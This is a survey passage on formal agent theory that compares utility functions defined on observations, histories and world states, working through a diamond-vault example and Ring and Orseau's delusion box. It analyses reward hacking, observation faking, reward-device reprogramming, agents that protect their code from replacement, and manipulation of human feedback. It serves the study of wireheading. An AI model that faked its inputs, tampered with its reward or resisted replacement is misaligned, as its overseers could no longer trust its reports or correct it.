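# Observation-based and world-directed utility functions in formal agent models

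## What can an agent's utility function be defined on?

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent that maximizes expected utility averages those numbers over the possible results of each action, weighted by probability, and takes the action with the highest average. Decision theory does not specify what counts as an outcome. The choice matters for an artificial agent because it learns about its surroundings only through sensors. Its designer can define utility on the sensor readings or on the things the sensors measure. The two kinds of agent behave much alike while the sensors work and nobody interferes with them. They behave differently when the agent can interfere with its own sensors, because an agent that values readings can then do well by making things look right, whereas an agent that values the things themselves does best when they are right, as far as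 it can tell.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) argued that three of the four kinds of agent they studied would use a "delusion box", a device for feeding themselves false observations, if they had one. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed computing utility from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its observations.

The same contrast appears in a philosophical argument about human well-being. Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that would stimulate a person's brain to produce any experience the person liked, such as writing a great novel, while the body floated in a tank and the person believed it was all real. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, and in a later version he explained that a person who takes pleasure in a success or a loving family "wants them to be so". Most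 participants did refuse in experiments by Weijers (84%) and by Hindriks and Douven (71%), according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. It is less clear whether their refusal shows that reality has value in itself. About a third of the refusers in Weijers's experiment had disregarded some part of the story, such as the assurance that the machine works, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, gives attachment to the status quo as a rival explanation. These doubts about psychology don't apply to a formal agent, because its designer specifies its preferences. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, note in a footnote that an agent built to maximize a reward signal would enter the machine, while an agent with a utility function on the state of the world would not.

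### A diamond in a vault

Suppose an agent has to keep a diamond in a vault that it can see only through one camera. It can guard the vault, in which case the diamond stays there with probability 0.8 and the camera shows accurately whether it is there. Or it can tape a picture of a diamond over the lens. The camera then always shows a diamond, but the vault is unguarded, and the real diamond stays with probability 0.5. The agent knows all of these numbers, so its choice does not depend on a mistaken belief.

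Let success have a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. If success means that the camera shows a diamond, guarding has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and taping has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If success means that the diamond is in the vault, guarding still has an expected utility of 0.8, but taping has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. An agent with the camera-based utility function therefore tapes the lens, while an agent with the diamond-based one stands guard, even though both assign the same probabilities. Everitt and Hutter (2016) give a similar example, in which someone decides to look inside the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

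### The agent and its environment

In the usual formalism, at each step t the agent takes an action aₜ, the environment moves from state sₜ₋₁ to state sₜ, and the agent receives an observation oₜ that depends on the new state. In the vault, a state has to record whether the diamond is there and whether tape covers the lens, because the picture depends on both. The agent never receives the state itself. It has only the history hₜ = a₁o₁…aₜoₜ, the record of its actions and observations. A policy is a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. In some versions, each observation also contains a reward rₜ, a number that works as a score.

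If the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the observation only on the present state, this setup is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP does not have to carry its whole history around. It can keep a belief state, a probability for each possible hidden state given everything so far:

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

The agent updates it in two moves. It first works out where its action has probably taken the environment, then reweights each state by how well that state explains the new observation:

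bₜ(s′) ∝ P(oₜ | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ₋₁(s)

The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the agent knows the probabilities in this formula, its belief state contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future.

The vault example shows how the update works. At the start, the agent is sure that the diamond is there and the lens is clear. If it guards, it gives the diamond a probability of 0.8 before looking. Seeing a diamond in the picture then raises the probability to 1, since an accurate camera would not show one otherwise. If it tapes the lens, it gives the diamond a probability of 0.5 before looking, and the probability stays there afterward because the picture would show a diamond in either case. The agent can therefore tape the lens and see a perfect diamond while still believing that the real one is only 50% likely to be there.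 What it does depends on whether its utility function takes its belief state or its observation as input.

An agent may also be unsure what sort of environment it is in. In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) represent this uncertainty with a set of candidate environments, each of which fully specifies how states change and produce percepts. The agent's prior gives each candidate ν a weight ξ(ν), and the probability of a history h is the weighted sum ξ(h) = Σ ξ(ν)·ν(h). Candidates that predicted the actual observations well gain weight as the history grows. The agent then has beliefs over pairs consisting of a candidate environment and a hidden state of that environment. The expected utility of a policy π is the average of u over everything that might happen under π, weighted by the agent's probabilities.

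Ring and Orseau write the calculation as a recursion. The value of taking action a after history h is an average over the observations that might follow:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

where ρ(o | ha) is the agent's present probability for the observation o. The value of a history is its own utility, times a weight w for how far in the future it lies, plus the value of the best action available next:

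v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The utility function u appears in only one place in the agent's definition, so a designer can change what the agent maximizes without changing how it predicts and plans.

Nobody builds systems that compute these sums over every describable environment. Everitt and Hutter defend the idealization in the 2018 report by arguing that an intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to it, so agents may converge on Bayesian reasoning as they improve. This argument is about the limit, and they warn against reading too much into such results for practical agents. The idealization is mostly a convenience when asking what a utility function takes as input, because it rules out poor reasoning as an explanation of odd behaviour.

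### AIXI

The best-known agent of this type is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of general intelligence. Its candidate environments are all the computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. A program's prior weight is 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI drops every program that contradicts its history and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining programs, assuming it will keep choosing actions the same way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as planning with a posterior belief over environments, and adds that brute-force versions would need very rapidly growing computing resources for linear gains in intelligence.

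AIXI is uncomputable, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls it a theoretical gold standard for a single agent. One of AIXI's known flaws is the "dogmatic prior" of Leike and Hutter, under which the agent starts with a strong belief that any departure from some fixed policy will bring zero reward forever. Such an agent may never test the belief and so never learn that it is false.

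*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls AIXI "dualistic" because it stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed input and output channels. This limits the kinds of tampering that the formalism can describe. It can represent a taped lens as a state of the environment in which the picture no longer depends on the diamond. But it can't represent an agent rewriting its own utility function, because the agent's program is not part of the environment and so its actions can't change it. To cover such cases, Everitt and Hutter had to add the agent's policy to their 2018 model as a variable that actions and states can alter.

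### Five inputs for a utility function

AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter defined it that way, but the same recursion would work equally well with other utility functions. The literature contains five main choices for a utility function's input.

A reward maximizer's utility is the sum of the numbers that arrive in its reward channel. This is r₁ + … + rₘ over a life of m steps, or a discounted sum Σ γᵗrₜ, with γ below 1, if its life has no end. In the vault, a detector on the camera feed could give a reward of 1 whenever it finds a diamond in the picture. Reward is appealing because the designer never has to define the task. As Everitt and Hutter put the case for it in 2016, the designer only has to give reward in proportion to how satisfied he or she is.

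An observation-based utility function u(o₁, …, oₘ) is defined on the whole stream of observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has a utility function of this type. Its designer writes a test g(o₁, …, oₜ) that returns 1 when the observations show that the agent has reached the goal. Reward maximization is the special case in which u depends only on the reward part of each observation.

History-based utility is defined on actions as well as observations, u(a₁o₁…aₘoₘ), so a designer can penalize conduct. A utility function for the vault might return 1 only if the picture shows a diamond and the agent has never taped the lens. Mennen (2012), in *A Utility-Maximizing Varient of AIXI*, grants that this is a little better than scoring observations alone, but objects that the prohibition would have to be perfect because the agent would exploit any flaw in it. For example, a rule against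 taping the lens would not cover propping up a monitor in front of the camera.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalizes AIXI to maximize any continuous utility function on histories. Continuity means roughly that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility as closely as one likes. Without it, there may be no best policy. In the paper's example, an agent receives 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t, with no discount for delay. The agent should take the action eventually, but waiting one more step always yields more, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter also had to define the utility of a history that ends, because some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output after finitely many steps. One can interpret the ending as the agent's death and give the unfinished history its own utility, or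 interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. This choice is easy to overlook when utility is a sum of non-negative rewards, because a history that has ended just collects no more reward.

These three inputs nest, because a reward is part of an observation and an observation is part of a history. A state is not part of a history. State-based utility, u(s₀, …, sₘ), takes the condition of the environment as its input, whether or not any sensor registers it. In the 2018 report Everitt and Hutter use a function of this form for the preferences of the human designer. Their 2016 paper sets it beside reward in the simplest possible case, one action and one result. With B for the agent's beliefs, the two agents maximize

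reward: V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) · Σᵣ B(r | s) · r

state: V(a) = Σₛ B(s | a) · u(s)

Both agents predict the state that follows the action. The reward maximizer then predicts the signal that state will produce and scores the signal. The other agent scores the state directly, and its formula does not include the signal. Its score of 0.5 for taping comes from its beliefs about unguarded vaults, and the picture does not affect it.

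The last input is the agent's own model of the world. Hibbard's utility function u(h, z) takes the history h and the sequence z of hidden states in the agent's learned model, and is averaged over z where the model leaves it uncertain. Mennen's own similar proposal scores a pair made up of a program that might be running the world and the agent's sequence of actions. Mennen reasons that the two together determine everything that happens.

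| Input | In symbols | A version for the vault: utility 1 if… | Guard | Tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | r₁ + … + rₘ | the detector on the camera feed pays out | 0.8 | 1 |
| Observations | u(o₁, …, oₘ) | the picture shows a diamond | 0.8 | 1 |
| Histories | u(a₁o₁…aₘoₘ) | the picture shows a diamond and the agent has not taped the lens | 0.8 | 0 |
| States | u(s₀, …, sₘ) | the diamond is in the vault | 0.8 | 0.5 |
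| States of the agent's model | u(h, z) | the model's variable for the diamond has the value "present" | 0.8 | 0.5, if the model is accurate |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, and much of the literature treats them as one. When Everitt and Hutter introduce Hibbard's agents in 2016, they write that the utility function maps "(internal representations of)" the environment state to numbers, and the words in parentheses are what separate the two rows. An agent has access to states only through some representation of them, so any state-based utility function that it can actually compute is a function on its model. Sometimes this causes no problem. In chess, Hibbard's example of a fully known environment, the designer can program the model in advance and define utility on it directly. But if an agent has learned about its vault from experience, its model may contain a variable that tracks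 the diamond, and very likely contains another that tracks the picture. The two always agree as long as the lens is clear. If the designer defines the utility function on the variable for the picture, taping scores 1 again.

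## Why would an agent that values its observations choose to fake them?

An agent that tapes the lens in the vault pays a price for it, since it can't guard the diamond at the same time. Ring and Orseau took that price away. They split the world into an inner environment, where everything a designer might care about happens, and a delusion box between the inner environment and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉₜ, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result:

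oₜ = dₜ(oᵉₜ)

The agent writes the function, which maps observations to observations. Each action aₜ = ⟨dₜ, aᵉₜ⟩ consists of a program dₜ for the box to run at that step and an ordinary action aᵉₜ for the inner environment. At the start the box runs the identity function, so the agent receives its observations unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so it cannot react to the tampering. With a box like this, an agent could guard the diamond while also turning every picture it receives into a picture of a diamond.

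The delusion box is an abstraction. Ring and Orseau study it because an intelligent agent will probably have a lot of control over its immediate surroundings, including whatever reaches its sensors. According to LessWrong's summary of the delusion box, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. The formal setting let Ring and Orseau ask whether agents that don't maximize reward would also control their own inputs.

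### Four agents and one box

All four of their agents use the recursion for v(h) given earlier and differ only in the utility function u and the weight w given to each future step. In the table, ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the environments that would have produced the observations in the history h in response to the actions in h.

| Agent | Utility u(h) | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | the next m steps, equally |
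| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations pass the test g, otherwise 0 | all steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h) | only the step that lies m steps ahead |

For the reward-seeker the box is an easy win. Its reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace the reward with 1, the maximum, and pass everything else through unchanged. Whether this looks worthwhile depends on how confident the agent is that the box exists. Call that credence P(DB), and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects from honest work if there is a box. Ring and Orseau compare two bounds. An agent that tries to use the box can expect an average reward of at least P(DB) · 1, even if the attempt earns nothing in worlds without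 a box. An agent that leaves the box alone can expect at most P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1, even if honest work earns the full reward in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

P(DB) > P(DB) · r̄ + 1 − P(DB)

P(DB) · (2 − r̄) > 1

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

If honest work yields 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box by the time its credence passes 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If honest work yields 0.9, the threshold is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A designer can raise the threshold by making honest work yield more, but unless it already yields the maximum, the threshold stays below 1 and a confident enough agent switches to the box.

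Both bounds assume the worst case for using the box, which is why Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses it "no later than" this point. Suppose instead that honest work yields r̄ whether or not the box exists, while a failed attempt still yields nothing. The condition is then P(DB) > r̄, which gives thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 in the two examples. Even these may be too high. Because an action has two parts, the agent could do its honest work and send a program to the box in the same step. If worlds without a box ignore the program, the attempt loses no reward, and any credence above zero that the box exists is enough.

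The weak point in the argument is how the agent comes to have a high P(DB). It doesn't know at first that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box by trying programs and watching how its observations change. Ring and Orseau assume in a footnote that the agent has already explored its environment and that P(DB) is as high as the argument requires. Hibbard restates the argument, remarks that it is not a complete proof, and writes that the agent can bring P(DB) arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. The agent can do this, but nothing guarantees that it will. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, repeats a theorem that goes back to Orseau's work in 2010. The theorem shows that in some environments, an agent of this kind decides that its policy is good enough, stops exploring, and falls short of the best policy from then on.

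The thesis also reports an experiment with the dogmatic prior mentioned earlier. An agent in a small grid started out almost sure that the squares next to it were traps, where it would lose 5 points per step forever. It waited in the corner for the entire run, losing 1 point per step, although the grid contained no traps. An agent with similar beliefs about reprogramming its sensors would never find the box. So the argument supports only the claim that a reward-seeker will use the box if it becomes confident enough that there is one. Later authors have put it more strongly. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, for example, cites Ring and Orseau for AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

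Still, an agent's ignorance of the box is a weak safeguard, because designers generally want their agents to explore, and exploration can reveal the box. Another grid in *AIXIjs* has a tile that lets the agent rewrite its sensors so that every reward reads about 10¹⁶, while the normal reward is 100. An agent that knows about this tile has no reason to do anything except go to it and rewrite its sensors.

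The goal-seeker fakes its goal to save time. Let n be the length of the shortest string of observations that passes the test g, and let l be the number of steps needed to pass it honestly. Each step of delay halves the payoff, so faking is worth at least P(DB) · 2⁻ⁿ and honest work is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. The agent will therefore use the box if P(DB) exceeds 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. Suppose a robot has to fetch a diamond, and it passes the test by observing a picture of the diamond in its gripper. If fetching takes five steps and the box can show the picture in one, the threshold is 2⁻⁴, or about 0.06. If the box saves ten steps, the threshold is about one in a thousand. If faking is no faster than fetching, the threshold reaches 1 and the agent no longer has a reason to cheat to save time. It might still have a reason to cheat if honest attempts sometimes fail, as they do in the vault.

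For the prediction-seeker, the argument depends on how many mistakes it takes to learn something. The kind of predictor Ring and Orseau have in mind makes about −log ρ(q) errors before it has learned an environment q, because each error rules out at least half of the remaining weight. Suppose the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and all environments with a box have a combined weight of 2⁻¹⁰. The agent needs about 100 errors to learn its own environment, but only about 10 to conclude that it contains a box. It can then have the box output endless zeros and never make another mistake. This argument is looser than the other two, because an agent might predict well for a long time without ever trying the box, and its history would then contain no evidence for one.

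Ring and Orseau compare this behavior to human drug use, and they think the comparison fits the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker better than the reward-seeker. The reward-seeker changes only the reward number and can still observe the world accurately, while the other two have to replace their observations and can no longer see the world.

### When the agent can die

Once a reward-seeker has set the box to 1, it can't get more reward, but it could still lose the reward it has. Ring and Orseau explore this by letting the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. The inner environment now contains the code, and an infinitely fast computer outside that environment runs whatever code is there. Each action has a third part, the code the agent proposes for its next version, and each observation includes the code that the environment actually installed. For comparison, they define a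 survival agent, whose utility is 1 as long as its code is the original code and 0 otherwise.

They then consider a special case in which only two programs are possible: the reward-seeker's own code, and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always sets the box to output 0. An optimal reward-seeker uses the box to get a reward of 1 whenever its code is intact, and it gets 0 whenever the simpleton has replaced it. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when the survival agent's utility is 1. Since both agents look equally far ahead, they choose the same actions. The box changes only the reward, so the reward-seeker can still see threats coming.

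Ring and Orseau conclude that real reward-seekers with access to a delusion box could "under reasonable circumstances" behave exactly like survival agents. However, a reward-seeker protects its code only because the code keeps the box running. If the environment replaced it with a program that also set the box to 1, the rewards would continue and the reward-seeker would have no reason to resist, while a survival agent would still resist.

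LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a version of a related thought experiment from Ring and Orseau's earlier work. An agent is offered an extremely high reward if it modifies itself so that it can never act again except by default, and a utility maximizer accepts. An agent with the delusion box would gain nothing from such an offer, because it already gets a reward of 1 at every step, the maximum in that setting.

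Survival also makes agents cautious. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it takes a certain action, then restores it. They argue that the survival agent eventually stops taking that action for good, so it would never find out if the action became harmless. The goal-seeker's behaviour is harder to predict. It might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then turn on the box. Or it might pursue its goal honestly, if that is less dangerous than being blind to the world. The prediction-seeker is in the worst position, because it has to observe the world to stay safe, and each observation risks a wrong prediction.

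### Why the knowledge-seeker abstains

The knowledge-seeker's utility is −ρ(h), so it does best when the environments that fit its history have as little total prior weight as possible. It therefore looks for observations that rule environments out. Suppose there are eight equally likely candidate environments, each with a delusion box, and each honest observation rules out half of those that remain. After three honest observations, one candidate is left, so ρ(h) is 1/8 and the agent's utility is −1/8. If the agent instead has the box show a diamond three times, it rules out nothing, because the box would run the same program and show the same thing in all eight environments. Then ρ(h) stays at 1 and the agent's utility is −1. In general, faked observations can't bring ρ(h) below the combined weight of all environments with a box, while honest ones can bring it down toward the weight of the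 true environment alone.

In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that an agent can't add new knowledge to the world for itself to find, because it already knows what it would be adding. He was "not 100% sure", but thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function that an agent can't satisfy by faking.

The knowledge-seeker's utility function is still defined on its history, not on the state of the world. So the problem with the other three agents must be that they value observations they can manufacture, not just that they value something about their observations. An agent can write a reward of 1, a picture of a diamond or a row of zeros into the box, but it can't write an observation that will surprise it. This holds only because ρ(h) takes into account the agent's actions, including the programs it sent. An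 agent that valued unusual-looking observations regardless of its own actions could write itself an unusual-looking string.

Ring and Orseau's argument covers an optimal knowledge-seeker that already knows which environment it is in when it plans. They say only that they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that the agent won't use the box *consistently*, so it may still run the box for a while to find out what the box does. Orseau later proved that the learning agent converges to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* he presented it as fully autonomous because it needs no teacher to hand out rewards.

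In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring found a related advantage for knowledge-seekers. In their setting, the environment can forge the agent's memory of its own history, and the agent can detect a forgery only if it remembers actions it would not have taken. Reward-seekers and prediction-seekers settle into predictable routines in some environments, so an environment that simulates the routine can forge their memories indefinitely. Orseau and Ring argue that a knowledge-seeker never becomes predictable enough for this and that an environment can fool it only finitely many times. They note that they have not ruled out forgeries that systematically transform a real history.

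### Noise

The original knowledge-seeker works only in deterministic environments, a serious flaw that Orseau admitted in the MIRI interview. In other environments it may mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which he granted one could well call self-delusion. The result about the delusion box is limited in the same way, because the box's programs are deterministic. If the box could draw on real randomness, the agent would probably have a reason to use the box.

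Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, repaired this by changing what counts as knowledge. Their agent, KL-KSA, values the reduction in its own uncertainty about which environment it is in. With w(ν) as its current credence in environment ν, and ξ as its overall prediction averaged over all of them, the information it expects from its next observation is

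G = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the predictions of ν differ from the overall prediction.

Suppose an agent can either watch a screen of static or try a switch. The screen shows one of 256 equally likely patterns at each step, so each pattern carries 8 bits of surprise. The switch does one of two things, each equally likely as far as the agent knows, so trying it gives 1 bit of surprise, but only the first time. An agent that values surprise therefore watches the screen. KL-KSA tries the switch, because G is 1 bit for the switch and zero for the static. G is zero for the static because every candidate environment assigns the same probabilities to the patterns, which makes KL(ν ‖ ξ) zero for all of them.

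*AIXIjs* tests this by comparing KL-KSA with two agents that value improbable observations, in a ten-by-ten grid with a source of noise next to the starting point. Those two stopped exploring and watched the noise, while KL-KSA explored normally. In a second grid, the only randomness came from a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. Over 50 runs of 200 steps each, with a model that treated each square separately, KL-KSA visited an average of 98.8% of the reachable squares, and the other two visited 86.9% and 72.7%.

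KL-KSA scored only 77.2% with a simpler model in which the dispenser's location was the only unknown. Once it had found the dispenser, it had nothing left to learn, so it valued all actions equally and wandered at random. By the same reasoning, a knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to avoid a delusion box only while it had something left to learn, and would be indifferent to the box after that.

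Like AIXI, these agents are theoretical ideals. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that with a finite horizon both kinds of knowledge-seeker have nearly optimal policies that are limit computable, meaning that an ordinary program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, although nobody can tell from the output when they have settled.

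### Is a knowledge-seeker any use to someone who wants a diamond?

Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best choice for building an artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would be a poor guard, because it would watch the diamond only as long as it could learn something from watching, and it might leave the vault open to learn what would happen. Hibbard objects more generally that knowledge-seekers have very specialized utility functions, while designers need a way to avoid self-delusion in agents with all sorts of goals. He meant model-based utility to provide one.

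An agent that leaves its sensors alone can still be harmful. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that curiosity, like reward maximization, can lead a universal agent to seek power, meaning states that keep many options open. Ring and Orseau's mortal knowledge-seeker has to protect its code because it needs that code to choose its actions intelligently. Unlike a survival agent, it must also go out and learn something.

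Most later work has added knowledge-seeking to agents that have some other goal. Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally acts like AIXI but switches to seeking knowledge whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount. The threshold shrinks over time, so the agent never permanently stops exploring. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, which is more likely to start a period of exploration the more it expects to learn from it. If Inq plans over a bounded horizon, its performance converges to the best possible in every computable environment. Trained systems use similar methods. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents rewarded for information gain explored more thoroughly than agents rewarded for novelty.

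*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that this much exploration is dangerous in worlds with traps. An agent that explores this much will also discover the delusion box, and failing to discover it was the only thing that might have kept a reward-seeker away. Valuing knowledge as well as reward would not stop the agent from using the box, because the box can change the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact. The agent can then fake its reward and keep learning about everything else.

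## Is it enough that the agent judges the future by its present utility function?

A reward maximizer treats the device that issues its rewards as part of the world and predicts what the device will output. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed the observation-utility maximizer, an agent whose own decision procedure contains the function the device computes. The agent predicts the histories an action might lead to, applies the function to each, and averages the results.

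Suppose a small computer in the vault reads the camera feed and awards 1 if the picture shows a diamond and 0 if it doesn't. The agent can still guard the vault or tape the lens, but it can also reprogram the computer to award 1 whatever the picture shows. If it reprograms the computer, nobody guards the vault, so the diamond stays with probability 0.5. The lens is clear, so the picture is accurate.

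A reward maximizer predicts that the reprogrammed computer will award 1 in either case. Reprogramming is therefore worth 1 to it, and guarding only 0.8. Dewey's agent calculates differently:

1. It predicts two equally likely histories after reprogramming, one with a picture of the diamond and one with a picture of an empty vault.
2. It applies the function it has now, from before the reprogramming, and gets 1 for the first history and 0 for the second.
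3. It averages these to 0.5, which is less than 0.8, and leaves the computer alone.

The agent may know that the reprogrammed computer would award 1 for an empty vault, but it doesn't use that number in its calculation. Demski and Garrabrant contrast this with efforts to defend the reward device, for example by making it punish any attempt to modify it. A reward maximizer that understands its situation still has a reason to take control of the device, including its punishments. Dewey's design removes that reason, so the device needs no defence against the agent.

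The name "observation-utility maximizer" can mislead, because Dewey's utility function takes the agent's whole interaction history as input, including its actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore class it as history-based in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Such a function may depend on the observations alone, but it doesn't have to.

### Learning the function

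Dewey also wanted agents that could start out unsure of their utility function. His value learner has a pool of candidate functions U and a rule P(U | h) for weighting them in light of the history h. It picks the action a with the highest value of

Σₕ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

where the inner sum runs over the candidates. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to someone who is either at home or at work. Say the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and looking up the person's location costs 0.1. If the drone judged every plan with its present half-and-half weights, any delivery would score 0.5, so looking up the location first would score only 0.4 and seem pointless. With the weights it would have after the lookup, that plan scores 0.9.

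This is still judging by the present function, because the inner sum is a fixed function of the history, and the drone has had that function from the start. "Present function" here has to mean the whole rule, including how the weights respond to evidence.

If its weights obey the laws of probability, a value learner of this kind can't expect its own actions to raise the probability of a candidate utility function that is easy to satisfy. But the designer still has to specify what counts as evidence, and for most purposes the evidence will come from people. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An agent that locates value in human preferences could have a reason to hand it out, since the new preferences would be easier to satisfy. The agent would also need to identify humans reliably, and merely decent object recognition could lead back to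 wireheading.

### Use and mention

Demski compares the difference between reward maximizers and Dewey's agents to the philosophical distinction between mentioning an expression and using it. "'Paris' has five letters" mentions the name, while "Paris is a city" uses it. Similarly, a reward maximizer pursues high output from *whatever function is in the utility module*, which could later be a different function, while Dewey's agent uses its present function to judge the future.

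Dewey solved what Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem arises when the designer has no utility function to install because the agent is supposed to satisfy a human whose preferences nobody can write down. The agent then has to refer to those preferences indirectly, so it could manipulate the human, much as a reward maximizer manipulates its reward device. Demski and Garrabrant concede that the analogy to the use-mention distinction doesn't obviously suggest a solution.

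Everitt and colleagues discuss two partial solutions. In the first, the agent treats the user's intended reward function as a fixed fact that it can learn about but can't change. In the second, the agent estimates what reward function the user would have settled on if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and then maximizes that function. Under suitable assumptions, the agent's only remaining reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative, but they point out that an agent might still interrogate the user by force. The first design also depends on the designer's account of how feedback relates to what the user wants. The agent can't learn that relation from data, because it never observes the intended reward.

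### A video of a bridge

Even when the designer has a function to install, the agent may be able to fool it. In another of Demski's examples, a designer who wants an agent to build bridges trains a classifier on recordings of successful bridge-building and of other things. The agent uses the classifier to judge predicted observations, as in Dewey's design. When the agent considers playing itself a video of a bridge being built, the classifier gives the predicted observations the highest score. The agent doesn't need to alter the classifier or mispredict anything, and it knows that no bridge will be built.

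The designer can add recordings in which a television is in front of the camera and label them as failures. But the designer can't anticipate every trick, and the agent may keep learning after the classifier stops. Demski next suggested having the classifier judge the states of the agent's world model instead, which raises other problems.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker already judges the future by its present utility function, because its test g is a fixed part of its definition and it applies g to the observations it predicts. It would still use the delusion box whenever doing so satisfied g sufficiently faster than acting without the box.

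### Two kinds of tampering

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. An agent tampers with the reward function if it exploits a bug in a video game to run code that rewrites its score, as some versions of *Super Mario* would allow. An example of input tampering is a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

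Let xₜ be whatever the function takes as input at time t, and θₜ the function's settings at that time. An agent planning at time k can maximize one of two sums over future times t:

judging by the later functions: Σ R(xₜ; θₜ)

judging by the present function: Σ R(xₜ; θₖ)

An action at time k comes too late to change θₖ, so an agent that maximizes the second sum gains nothing directly from changing the settings. It can still change xₜ, and if xₜ is an observation, the agent can raise the sum by faking it. To raise the sum when xₜ is the state of the vault, the agent has to affect the vault itself.

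The choice of utility function and the choice of its input are independent, so there are four kinds of agent. The table shows expected utilities in the vault example, and guarding has an expected utility of 0.8 in every cell.

| | Judges observations | Judges states |
|---|---|---|
| **By the function in force later** | Reprogram 1, tape 1. AIXI and the reward-seeker, if the reward device counts as their function | Reprogram 1, tape 0.5. A reward maximizer whose device reads the state directly |
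| **By the present function** | Reprogram 0.5, tape 1. The goal-seeker, the prediction-seeker, the bridge-builder, and Dewey's agent if its function reads only observations | Reprogram 0.5, tape 0.5. Everitt and Hutter's agent with utility on states; Hibbard's agents, if their model is accurate |

Only an agent in the bottom right cell is sure to guard the diamond. The knowledge-seekers also belong in the bottom row, but they fall between the two columns because they judge whole histories. A version of Dewey's agent that penalized taping would also fall between the columns.

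AIXI's place is debatable. Its formula contains a fixed function that adds up the numbers in the reward channel. If that is its utility function, AIXI belongs in the bottom left cell, and reprogramming the computer is one more way to fake an observation. AIXI reprograms the computer whether or not we describe it this way. Everitt and colleagues likewise accept that whether an agent has tampered with its reward function depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function.

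In one example of input tampering, an agent in a small grid has to bring diamonds to a goal area but can see only four squares at a time. By stepping on a certain tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture stuck to the lens. It gets the most reward by filling all four squares with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area. Judging the future by its present reward function would not change this plan, because that function stays the same throughout. Losing its sight may still deter such an agent, but not if the reward function uses a separate camera whose view the agent can fake instead.

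### Will the agent keep its utility function?

An agent that can rewrite its own code might start out in the bottom right cell and then move itself to another one. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that a capable agent would avoid this, since its present goals are more likely to be met if its future self still has them. Hibbard proved a version of the claim as Proposition 4 of the paper on model-based utility. In the proof, a policy chooses both the next action and the policy that will be in charge afterward. The best such policy, π*, always chooses itself as its successor, on three assumptions:

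- the agent discounts the future at a constant rate per step
- the environment can't read or write the agent's program
- the agent switches policies only for a strict improvement

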